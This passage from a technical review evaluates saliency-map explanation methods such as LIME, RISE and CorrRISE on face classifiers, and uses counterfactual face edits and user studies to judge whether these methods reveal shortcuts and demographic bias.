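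$$\text{deletion score} = \int_0^1 a(p)\,dp,$$

which is the area under the curve. The insertion score is the area under the opposite curve, which the program traces by adding the pixels to a blank picture in the same order.

The smile classifier from the earlier example gives a score of 0.1, plus 0.6 if the mouth is visible and 0.2 if the eyes are. Suppose that the mouth, eyes and background are equally large and that the score changes linearly as each is removed. If a map ranks them correctly, removing them in that order lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, then to 0.1, where it stays. The average scores during the three steps are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so the deletion score is their mean, 0.3.

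| Order on the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth, eyes, background | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Eyes, mouth, background | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Background, eyes, mouth | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Both measures depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map that gave the eyes 99% of the mouth's importance would score as well as one that gave them the correct one-third. There is no fixed pass mark, since no map of this photograph could get a deletion score below 0.3. A single score therefore means little, but the scores are useful for comparing methods on the same classifier and photographs.

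A more serious problem is that the deletion test is circular for LIME and RISE, because it evaluates their maps by covering parts of the photograph, which is also how they make the maps. For example, the hair-colour classifier mistakes a black patch on a woman's chin for a beard, so LIME wrongly marks the bare chin as important. The deletion test also blacks out the chin, which lowers the score for "blond" and makes the map appear correct. Using a different fill for the test than for the map would help, but a network may react to a grey patch much as it does to a black one.

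### LIME and RISE against methods made for faces

Mery, in *True Black-Box Explanation in Facial Analysis*, proposed a masking method called MinPlus that involves no random sampling. It uses soft-edged circular spots on a regular grid to make four maps:

- The first records how much the score falls when the program removes one spot from the photograph.
- The second records the score when the program shows one spot alone on a black picture.
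- The third comes from repeatedly removing whichever spot lowers the score most.
- The fourth comes from repeatedly adding whichever spot raises the score most.

MinPlus averages the four maps and smooths the result. The separate maps contain information that LIME lacks. The first map would mark the mouth and eyes only for the both-needed classifier, and the second would mark them only for the either-or classifier. The average of all four is the same for both classifiers, so an auditor should look at the separate maps before averaging them.

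Mery ran LIME, RISE and a version of RISE with soft-edged masks five times each on one angry face, and each method's maps differed visibly between runs. This is a reason for caution, but each run used only 500 masks, half of LIME's default number and an eighth of the smallest number that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE. Mery notes that averaging several runs would solve the problem, but a satisfactory average would take more than 30 minutes, compared with about 3 for a single run and 4.5 for MinPlus.

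Mery also compared the methods on a detector that finds people wearing face masks, scoring each map by how well it matched the box that the detector drew around the face. Averaged over 20 photographs, MinPlus scored 0.90, RISE 0.83 and a hybrid of LIME and RISE 0.67, where 1 is perfect. However, this measure rewards maps for being plausible. If the detector had relied on something outside the box, a faithful map would have marked it and scored lower.

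CorrRISE, Lu and colleagues' variant of RISE, is for verification systems, which compare two photographs of faces. It covers one photograph with ten black squares at random positions and records the system's similarity score for the pair. After 1,000 repetitions, it calculates the correlation between each pixel's visibility and the score. Pixels with a positive correlation raise the score when visible, and those with a negative correlation lower it.

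The correlation removes the constant that makes raw RISE maps hard to read. If $f$ is the similarity and $M$ is a pixel's mask value, then

$$\text{RISE} = \mathbb{E}[f] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f, M)}{\mathbb{E}[M]}, \qquad \text{CorrRISE} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f, M)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_M},$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations. If every pixel is visible equally often, both formulas rank the pixels in the same order, given the same masks and enough of them. Any advantage of CorrRISE in a deletion test must then come from its different masks or from lower sampling noise.

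Lu and colleagues compared the methods on ArcFace, a widely used verification system, with matching pairs from three collections. LFW contains ordinary photographs, CPLFW pairs photographs with different head poses, and CALFW pairs photographs taken at different ages. They adapted the deletion and insertion scores by tracking the system's accuracy over the whole collection instead of its score on one picture. xFace is another masking method, designed for faces, and FGGB is a gradient method. Each table cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score, in percent.

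| Method | LFW | CPLFW | CALFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.0 / 68.9 | 39.5 / 59.9 | 47.2 / 69.3 |
| LIME | 35.7 / 80.8 | 26.6 / 72.7 | 34.0 / 78.6 |
| RISE | 34.5 / 82.8 | 31.3 / 68.2 | 32.4 / 80.4 |
| MinPlus | 29.7 / 83.5 | 24.6 / 69.8 | 29.4 / 79.9 |
| FGGB | 25.7 / 84.4 | 21.4 / 73.0 | 26.3 / 80.0 |
| xFace | 25.5 / 87.1 | 20.7 / 76.7 | 24.2 / 83.8 |
| CorrRISE | 23.4 / 87.2 | 18.0 / 78.5 | 22.6 / 83.8 |

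On LFW, the system still matched an average of 34.5% of the pairs over the whole course of removal when RISE set the order, compared with 23.4% when CorrRISE did. Neither LIME nor RISE was consistently better, but both performed much better than Grad-CAM. Lu and colleagues describe the LIME and RISE maps as too broad, with high importance spread over much of the face. A broad map could hide a small shortcut such as an earring.

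Circularity does not explain the whole ranking. If the test simply favoured masking methods, LIME, RISE and MinPlus should have beaten FGGB, which doesn't mask anything, but all three had worse deletion scores. The table lacks two useful baselines, a random order and a fixed map that always marks the centre of the face, so nobody can tell how much of LIME's score comes from its response to the system and how much from marking the centre. Lu and colleagues did apply CorrRISE to a network with random weights and got meaningless maps, so CorrRISE at least isn't just marking the centre.

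Small differences in the table are not very reliable. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023) ran a similar test on LFW with the same verification system in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*. In that test, xFace had a deletion score of 35.2, slightly worse than RISE's 34.4. In the later paper, xFace improved to 25.5 while RISE barely changed, at 34.5. Both papers used the version of xFace considered best, so the change in its score probably came from a difference in version or settings. That change was larger than the gap between LIME and MinPlus.

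All these results are for matching pairs. When a system already gives two faces a low similarity score, covering part of one face barely lowers the score further, so masking methods have little to measure. On non-matching pairs from LFW, CorrRISE's deletion score was 79.6, compared with 45.0 for FGGB. Lu and colleagues improved CorrRISE's score to 63.7 by also pasting parts of the second face into the first, which can change the similarity a lot. They did not test LIME or RISE on non-matching pairs. An auditor would often want to explain why a system wrongly rejected two photographs of the same person, and those pairs also have low similarity.

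### Faces that wear masks

Medical masks provide a rough check on maps that explain a face verification system's decisions. If only one of two photographs shows a mask, the mask cannot be a real similarity between the faces, so a map of similar regions should leave it out. In an example from Lu and colleagues, MinPlus marked the mask as similar, while CorrRISE marked only the uncovered parts of the face as similar. In other examples, CorrRISE marked masks and another person's face in front of the subject as dissimilar.

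A mark on the mask could come from a fault in the system rather than in the map. For example, the system might respond to the outline of the jaw under the fabric. MinPlus's smoothing is a more likely cause, because it spreads importance from the nose to whatever lies just below it. CorrRISE left the mask unmarked, which supports this explanation, but one pair of photographs is not enough to confirm it.

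The 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues also has scores for a whole collection of partly covered faces, WebFace-Occ:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 28.0 | 84.3 |
| LIME | 24.0 | 82.2 |
| MinPlus | 18.3 | 89.2 |
| CorrRISE | 13.2 | 89.7 |

MinPlus came second on both measures despite its mistake on the mask. A method with a good average score can therefore still produce false alarms, the errors an auditor looking for shortcuts would most need to avoid.

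CorrRISE covers one photograph at a time because Lu and colleagues noticed that the face recognition system can match two unrelated faces if both have black squares on them. This is a clear case of missingness bias, since the squares themselves make the photographs similar. Lu and colleagues' deletion test appears to cover both photographs, so the same false resemblance may have affected the scores.

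### The inpainting game

In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne designed a test that avoids black patches. They used an image generator to replace one region of a person's face, such as the nose, with realistic new content, a technique called inpainting. This creates an artificial double that differs from the person only in that region. If the nose was replaced, a verification system that can tell the two apart must be using the nose, so a correct map of what separates them should mark only the nose.

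The game starts with 561 photographs of 95 people. For each photograph, the team made eight doubles, each with a different region replaced: the cheeks and jaw, the mouth, the nose, the eyebrows, the left eye, the right eye, the left half of the face, or the right half. An explanation method receives one photograph of a person, other photographs of the same person, and doubles of those other photographs that all have the same region replaced. It has to map the parts of the first photograph that make it match the person better than the doubles.

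Most replacements were too subtle for the systems to detect, so the team kept only the cases in which a system reliably separated the two identities. For ResNet-101, this left 543 of 3,648 cases. This filtering matters because a map cannot be expected to show a difference that the network does not respond to.

To grade a map, the program pastes pixels from a double of the first photograph over the corresponding pixels that the map marks. The method has never seen this double. If the system now identifies the face as the double, the marked pixels matter. The two versions are identical outside the replaced region, so marking pixels there cannot help, and the program counts them as false alarms. The table shows how often the identity flipped for the ResNet-101 when a map could mark 1% or 5% of the pixels outside the region.

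| Method | All regions, 1% | Nose, 1% | Eyes, 1% | Eyebrows, 1% | All regions, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 69.1% | 62.7% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 74.0% | 50.3% | 6.5% | 79.2% |
| Mean EBP | 14.3% | 20.8% | 56.5% | 1.0% | 62.6% |

DISE is an extension of RISE. The other two methods use excitation backpropagation (EBP), which traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Subtree EBP starts from the internal units that contribute most to separating the person from the double.

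Masking helped most clearly on the eyebrows. Subtree EBP nearly always failed on them at the stricter limit but succeeded 94.2% of the time at the looser one. Williford and colleagues explain that the network does not represent eyebrows separately from eyes, so a map drawn from its internal units cannot separate them either. DISE covers patches of the picture and does not depend on how the network divides up a face. However, Subtree EBP did better than DISE on LightCNN, a shallower network.

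These results are only indirect evidence about LIME and RISE, because Williford and colleagues tested neither. They found that blurred fill worked better than grey for DISE, which covers just two small spots at a time. DISE also needs access to the network's internals, because it uses an EBP map to decide where to place the spots. It never covers the half of the picture that the EBP map ranks lowest, to avoid using masks on the background. This makes it efficient for finding a nose but could make it miss a background shortcut.

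Even so, the game comes closer than any other test to providing a known correct answer on real faces. Deletion scores involve no known answer, and planted shortcuts are usually simple marks such as squares and watermarks. In the game, the cue is a natural part of a face, and the network's response to it is confirmed. However, the answer covers only what separates a person from one particular double. A system that relied mainly on hairstyle could still notice a new nose when everything else was the same. To test for reliance on hair or background, an auditor would have to replace those areas, which are not among the eight regions.

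### Maps that work better for some people

An average score can hide differences between groups. In *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023) applied two explanation tools to presentation attack detectors, which recognise when someone holds up a photograph or wears a disguise to fool a face recognition system. The detectors had different levels of bias, and the researchers found clear signs that explanation quality differed by gender.

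Lu and colleagues saw no significant demographic bias in CorrRISE, but they based this on a few example maps from varied groups. Someone judging so few maps by eye would notice only a very large difference. Since many shortcuts in face classifiers involve gender, an auditor should score the maps separately for women and men. If maps of blond men were worse than maps of blond women, the method would be weakest on the people for whom a hair-colour shortcut causes the most errors.

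### Changing skin tone and removing hair

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. A saliency map could not show whether skin tone was the cause, because skin covers most of the face. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, therefore used counterfactual edits that changed only the skin tone.

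They used 1,204 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They first found that light and dark skin in these pictures differed almost entirely in brightness, not hue. One editing method shifted the brightness of the whole picture by a fixed amount. A slower method, based on optimal transport, changed the distribution of brightness to match that of another skin type and produced more realistic pictures.

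IBM's Watson classifier scores each face from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Lightening the skin of the dark-skinned women changed this score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of them with the first method and 76.6% with the second. Of 212 dark-skinned women, only 5 became correctly classified with the first method and 9 with the second. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

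This slightly understates the result. Watson was right about 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and wrong about roughly 37, and the more realistic edit corrected 9 of those errors, about a quarter. But 9 corrections would raise accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, and the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women was 16 points, so most of the gap must have another cause.

The team next suspected that hair length contributed to the errors, because 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. They could not edit hair convincingly, so they compared groups and then trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair.

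| Women | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned | 75% | 92% |
| Light-skinned | 90% | 99.5% |

Watson was clearly less accurate on women with short hair. But the accuracy gap between skin types persisted in the classifiers whose input excluded hair. One of them, which used features from Watson, correctly classified 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues inferred that hair was also unimportant.

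The cropping experiment does not prove this, because it tested new classifiers instead of Watson. Without hair in the image, a classifier has to use other features, so its errors do not show what Watson did when hair was visible. The table is better evidence. In these photographs, 72% of dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of light-skinned women. Giving both groups the same mix of hair lengths would raise Watson's accuracy on dark-skinned women by only about 4 points. Hair length therefore affected Watson's answers but explained only a small part of the gap.

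Finally, the team used a program to search each photograph for the simplest partial image that a network trained on CelebA would still classify the same way. The partial images of women kept the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips often pink or red, while those of men kept the nose and forehead. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that lip and eye makeup strongly predicts "female", probably because the celebrities in the training photographs wear so much of it.

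These partial images are a kind of saliency map that preserves colour, so they are more informative than a heat map. They suggest that the network responds to red lips, not just to something around the mouth. They do not show that makeup is necessary, and the team did not add or remove makeup to measure its effect. The lips might also have stood out because of their shape, which the team also suspected.

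### Synthetic faces that differ in one property

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) edited hair as well as skin using StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People rated 5,000 of these faces for skin tone, hair length, perceived gender and other properties. The team used the ratings to find directions in which to change the numbers, each altering one property, and adjusted them to keep the other properties as steady as possible.

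The researchers made eight faces from each of 1,000 starting points, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each property of each face, and the researchers treated the gender ratings as the correct answers. They then removed unrealistic faces, ambiguous faces and children, which left 5,335 faces.

The team tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace. On real photographs of members of parliament, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, skin tone made no consistent difference when hair length and gender were the same, but the classifiers misclassified women with short hair more often than women with longer hair.

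To separate the effects of all the rated properties, they fitted the model

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

in which each $x_j$ is 1 if a face has a certain property, such as a beard or short hair, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how much the property changes the odds of an error when the other properties stay the same. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, and skin tone had a negligible one. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the apparent skin-tone bias probably arose because the dark-skinned women in the real photographs tended to have shorter hair.

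Both studies thus found that skin tone itself had little effect, but they disagree about hair, perhaps partly because they tested different classifiers. Editing only skin tone may also miss errors related to face shape. The shape of the lips and cheekbones differs on average between women of African and European descent, and a classifier may make errors because it has seen too few faces with certain shapes. On real photographs, Watson was still less accurate on long-haired women with dark skin than on those with light skin, so hair length cannot fully explain that classifier's lower accuracy on dark-skinned women.

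Which photographs to add to the training data depends on what is thought to cause the errors. The error rates on real photographs suggest adding photographs of dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and teenagers.

### Lipstick and smiles

In *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used similar edits to test a smile classifier trained on CelebA. They also generated faces from lists of numbers, but used CelebA's labels instead of new human ratings to find the directions for editing. For each attribute, they took 800 photographs with it and 800 without, worked out the numbers that would generate each face, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets. Moving a face's numbers one step in the direction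 that best separates the sets adds the attribute to that face.

They balanced the sets so that smiling was equally common in both. Otherwise the direction for lipstick might have included a smile, because women in CelebA smile more often than men. They then counted how many answers changed after one step.

| Attribute added | "Smiling" became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" became "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
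| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Heavy makeup | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Youth | 7.0% | 2.6% |

Any change to a picture will flip some borderline answers, but random flips should occur in both directions. Here, makeup almost always pushed the answer towards "smiling", and facial hair pushed it away. The classifier seems to have learned to associate feminine faces with smiling.

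The classifier's errors on real photographs support this. It wrongly reported a smile for 17.5% of unsmiling people with lipstick and 12.1% of those without. It missed the smiles of 4.2% of smiling people with lipstick and 11.3% of those without. These photographs were not edited, so flaws in the image generator cannot explain the pattern.

### What an edit shows that a map does not

LIME and RISE maps show which regions of a face matter to a classifier, but not which properties of those regions matter. For this smile classifier, either map would probably mark the mouth without revealing that the classifier relies on lipstick. Adding lipstick to a face without changing the expression can reveal this, because it tests the effect of lipstick separately.

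The drawback is that someone has to name the property first, which a saliency map does not require. Denton and colleagues could test many properties because CelebA comes with 40 labels, but they would miss a cue that nobody has labelled, such as the camera angle.

An edit can also miss a shortcut. If a classifier recognises women by either lipstick or long hair, removing the lipstick from a long-haired woman does not change its output. Changing several properties in every combination, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with skin, hair and gender, avoids this problem for the properties included. But the number of combinations doubles with each added property, so an auditor can test only a few at once.

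The opposite error occurs when an edit changes more than intended. When Denton and colleagues raised the cheekbones, the mouth changed too. They disregarded the result because a smile classifier should respond to changes in the mouth. Their makeup edits sometimes also altered beards or hair length, so some of the 16.3% attributed to lipstick may be due to other signs of gender. The generator used by Balakrishnan and colleagues often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. The beard would make him easier to recognise as male, which may be why long hair did not seem to cause errors on men.

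Human ratings of the edited faces provide some protection against unintended changes. People had rated the beards, so Balakrishnan and colleagues could partly correct for them in the model. They noticed too late that the generator also tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into women. Nobody had rated earrings, so the model could not separate their effect from the effects of the other changes. A gender classifier that relied on earrings would have classified those faces more accurately, and the test could have underestimated its errors on dark-skinned women without earrings.

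A saliency map could help catch such mistakes. If LIME marked the ears on the edited faces, the auditor would have reason to look for a change there and repeat the test without earrings. Maps and edits are therefore more useful together, because the auditor can use the map to decide where to look and the edit to test which property there affects the answer.

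## Whether people notice the shortcut from the map

Using a map to decide where to look works only if the reader notices something wrong on it. Several teams have tested whether people do by showing them maps of faulty models. None tested RISE. Two tested LIME, but only one of them used a model with a known shortcut.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

For LIME's best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

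In one study, 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as huskies or wolves. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the questions again. Three independent judges decided whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

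| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps probably helped students notice the shortcut, but the study cannot show how much. A careful reader could have found it from the predictions alone, because snow matched the classifier's answer in all ten photographs and the animal matched it in only eight. Twelve students mentioned snow before they saw any maps. The others then saw the same photographs again, and hearing the same question twice may have made them think they had missed something. Ribeiro and colleagues had no group that answered twice without maps, so nobody knows how many of the additional 13 students would have thought of snow anyway.

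Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the test with proper comparison groups. They recruited 242 people online and divided them into eight groups of about 30. Three times, each person saw five photographs of wolves or huskies with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without any maps. Half of the answers they saw were wrong, so someone who judged only by the animal would do no better than chance. Six groups also saw maps of the model. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps that marked eye-catching areas and had nothing to do with the model. The table shows how often people in six of the groups predicted the model's answer correctly.

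| Maps shown | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Plain gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

People predicted the model's behavior significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no maps. Of the three, occlusion is the most similar to LIME and RISE, since it covers one patch of the picture at a time and records the change in the score. The study did not ask people to name the cue, but they could hardly have predicted the model's mistakes so well without noticing the background. This is better evidence than the original study provided that a map can expose a shortcut like snow.

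Colin and colleagues also found that deletion scores poorly predicted how much the maps helped people, and some of the methods that scored best helped least. On the wolf photographs, simpler maps helped more, with simplicity measured by how well a map compressed as an image file. That may favour LIME's few patches and RISE's smooth blobs over speckled gradient maps, though participants saw no LIME or RISE maps.

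### Doubting a model without rejecting it

Studies that asked people whether a model was good enough to use have had less encouraging results. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

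One of the models had learned ten dog breeds from pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and a canyon for beagles. The table shows the median rating, then the mean, for this model and a normal one.

| Maps shown | Normal model | Background-reliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

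Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people were unsure about the faulty model and did not clearly reject it. The medians support this, but the results differed greatly between methods. People who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model more than 1.5 points lower than the normal one, while those who saw integrated gradients rated it slightly higher. For every method, most people said the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected. Many had therefore noticed a problem, but some still recommended the model.

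Participants gave much lower ratings to models that gave visibly wrong labels, such as one trained on random labels, and they mostly cited the wrong labels rather than the maps as their reason. The background-reliant model probably made few visible mistakes because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures.

This study had no group that saw predictions without maps, so the low ratings might partly reflect the pictures rather than the maps. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, point out that animals pasted onto new backgrounds look artificial, which can make people suspect the background even without a map.

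The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues did include such a group. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one group about possible spurious cues. Participants then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale, using either one of three kinds of explanation or the predictions alone. The first kind was SmoothGrad, the only saliency map of the three. The second was TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that someone has defined with example pictures. The third showed the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

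| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale, with or without a warning. People who saw only predictions gave it a 4, so the maps seem to have lowered its rating by a point. They did not lower the normal model's rating. Medians on this scale are too coarse to support much more than that.

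### Studies with faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested maps of a face model known to rely on a shortcut in the background. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess a person's age from a photograph. Most also saw a model's guess, and some of those saw an integrated-gradients map with it.

The guesses always came from the same sound model, but the maps came from different sources. Some people saw that model's own maps, which mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the areas around the mouth and nose. Others saw maps from a model trained on photographs in which the brightness of everything outside the face depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face. Another group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

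Participants rated from 1 to 7 how understandable and reasonable the explanations were. The sound model's maps averaged 5.37, the background-reliant model's 5.05 and the random blobs 4.71. Some people noticed the problem, and one described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall", but the averages barely differ. The question also combined two qualities, so someone may have given a high score to a map that was easy to understand but highlighted the wrong place.

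Chu and colleagues also measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. None of the faulty maps significantly reduced this measure of trust, but the estimates were imprecise, so the random maps could still have moved people's guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the model's. This part of the study is weaker evidence that people miss shortcuts, because it was sensible to follow a model whose guesses were off by an average of 8.5 years, compared with 10.0 for people without help. One participant wrote that the model did badly at recognising the face but that its ages mostly sounded right.

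*Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025) suggests that maps can lead people towards the worse of two face models. The researchers trained a fair face-recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces. They trained two biased models, one that saw dark-skinned faces only from the front and one that saw light-skinned faces only from the front. Forty people each made 32 comparisons between LRP maps from different models.

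People comparing the fair model with the model with only frontal dark-skinned faces favoured the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is consistent with guessing (p = .36). When the alternative was the model with only frontal light-skinned faces, they favoured the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = .005). Their confidence did not reliably indicate which model was fair.

The second result may be less certain than its p-value suggests. The reported figures are consistent with about 320 choices per pairing, or eight per person, and a binomial test treats all of them as independent. If a few people consistently preferred the look of one model's maps, the uncertainty would be larger.

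The study also provides little evidence about spurious regions, because the bias was in the poses included in the training data. A model trained without light-skinned faces in profile may do badly on such faces even though it uses the right features. Its maps then highlight no spurious region. Measuring accuracy on profile photographs separately for each skin tone would reveal this bias more directly than any map.

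*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested LIME and other explanations on 280 laypeople in seven groups. Participants first saw how an expression classifier had labelled 14 faces, half of them wrongly. They then saw 28 new faces without the classifier's labels. For each one, they named the expression and guessed the label the classifier would give. One group saw no explanations. Others saw LIME, SHAP or gradient maps. The rest saw explanations based on facial action units, a standard list of muscle movements such as raising the inner brow or parting the lips, presented as text, as outlines drawn on the face, or as both.

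None of the purely visual explanations, including LIME, significantly improved people's guesses about the classifier, but the text did, with or without the outlines. Nahulanthran and colleagues also measured whether people expected the classifier to agree with them when it was right and to disagree when it was wrong. All three versions of the muscle-movement explanations improved this measure, while LIME, SHAP and gradient maps did not.

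These results don't show that muscle movements are a better way to find shortcuts. The program that detected the movements took the classifier's answer as an input, so the text may have hinted at that answer. Colin and colleagues hid their maps during the test rounds to prevent this kind of leak. A list of muscle movements also can't include glasses, lipstick or the background. If a classifier recognised happiness from lipstick, the explanation would still describe the lips and cheeks, so it would be plausible but unfaithful.

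### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the researchers asked people different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked how the classifier told the animals apart, which prompts people to name a cue. In both of their studies, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people would recommend the model, and a person can spot a shortcut and still recommend a model whose answers look right. Sixt and colleagues saw this in their pilot studies, where people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A middling rating is therefore poor evidence that someone failed to notice the shortcut.

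The kind of cue probably matters more. Snow is unusually easy to recognise on a map. In another experiment by Colin and colleagues, the model often confused two species of fox, and none of the maps helped. They think this is because maps show locations but not properties. Across their experiments, maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike.

Faces are more like the fox example than the wolf example, because a map would highlight the mouth whether the classifier relied on a smile, lipstick or the shape of the lips. LIME avoids this ambiguity for text because its explanation lists the words the classifier relied on. For example, it showed that a classifier recognised posts about atheism partly by the word "Posting", which came from the message headers.

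Sixt and colleagues designed a test with overlapping cues, using pictures of simple block animals in two classes that differed in leg position. The animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also linked to the class, and the model used both. Because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the team expected saliency maps to work poorly and did not test them. They compared two other kinds of explanation with a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's score. One kind showed example images with regions that matched patterns the network had learned. The other gradually altered a picture to change the model's answer, much like a counterfactual edit.

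Among 240 participants, highlighted regions were worse than the grid at revealing which properties the model used. Altered pictures did about as well as the grid overall, though they helped people identify some properties more accurately. This matters for audits because a grid takes very little work to make. A grid that sorts photographs of blond people by a classifier's score for "blond" might put many of the men at the low end, where anyone could see them. But in an earlier study with 50 people, participants struggled to find both biases from the grid alone.

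There is little evidence that warning people about shortcuts helps them notice one. In the 2022 study, the warning lowered the shortcut model's median rating only for people who used TCAV. That may be because TCAV scores named concepts, so people who suspect a concept can look up its score. People with a SmoothGrad map still have to decide whether a bright patch is a problem. Warning people about "spurious cues" may also help less than telling them to check, for example, whether the mouth affects a hair-colour classifier.

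The choice of pictures can make a shortcut easy or nearly impossible to notice. The ten wolf and husky photographs included an exception of each kind, and Colin and colleagues made sure half of the model's answers were wrong. Random photographs would contain far fewer exceptions. For example, ten random photographs from CelebA's training set have only about an 8% chance of including a blond man.

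In an experiment with text, Ribeiro and colleagues studied how the choice of examples affects people's judgment of a classifier. People compared two classifiers of religious posts and picked the one they thought would work better in the real world. The worse one had higher accuracy on ordinary test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower accuracy on a new set of websites (57.3% against 69.0%). With LIME explanations, most people picked the better one. They did better when a program chose examples that together covered many important words than when the examples were random. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to do this for images. For faces, named regions could replace words, so the auditor would see some photographs in which the hair mattered most and others in which the mouth or the background did.

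Expertise explains less than expected about who notices a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues chose graduate students because the task requires some understanding of spurious correlations, and the students did well. But Colin and colleagues' online participants, most of whom were probably not specialists, also learned to predict the wolf classifier's outputs. The mostly experienced participants in the 2020 study hesitated to reject a model that relied on backgrounds. These studies differed too much in other ways to isolate the effect of training. For a face classifier, knowing the training data may be more useful than knowing how neural networks work.
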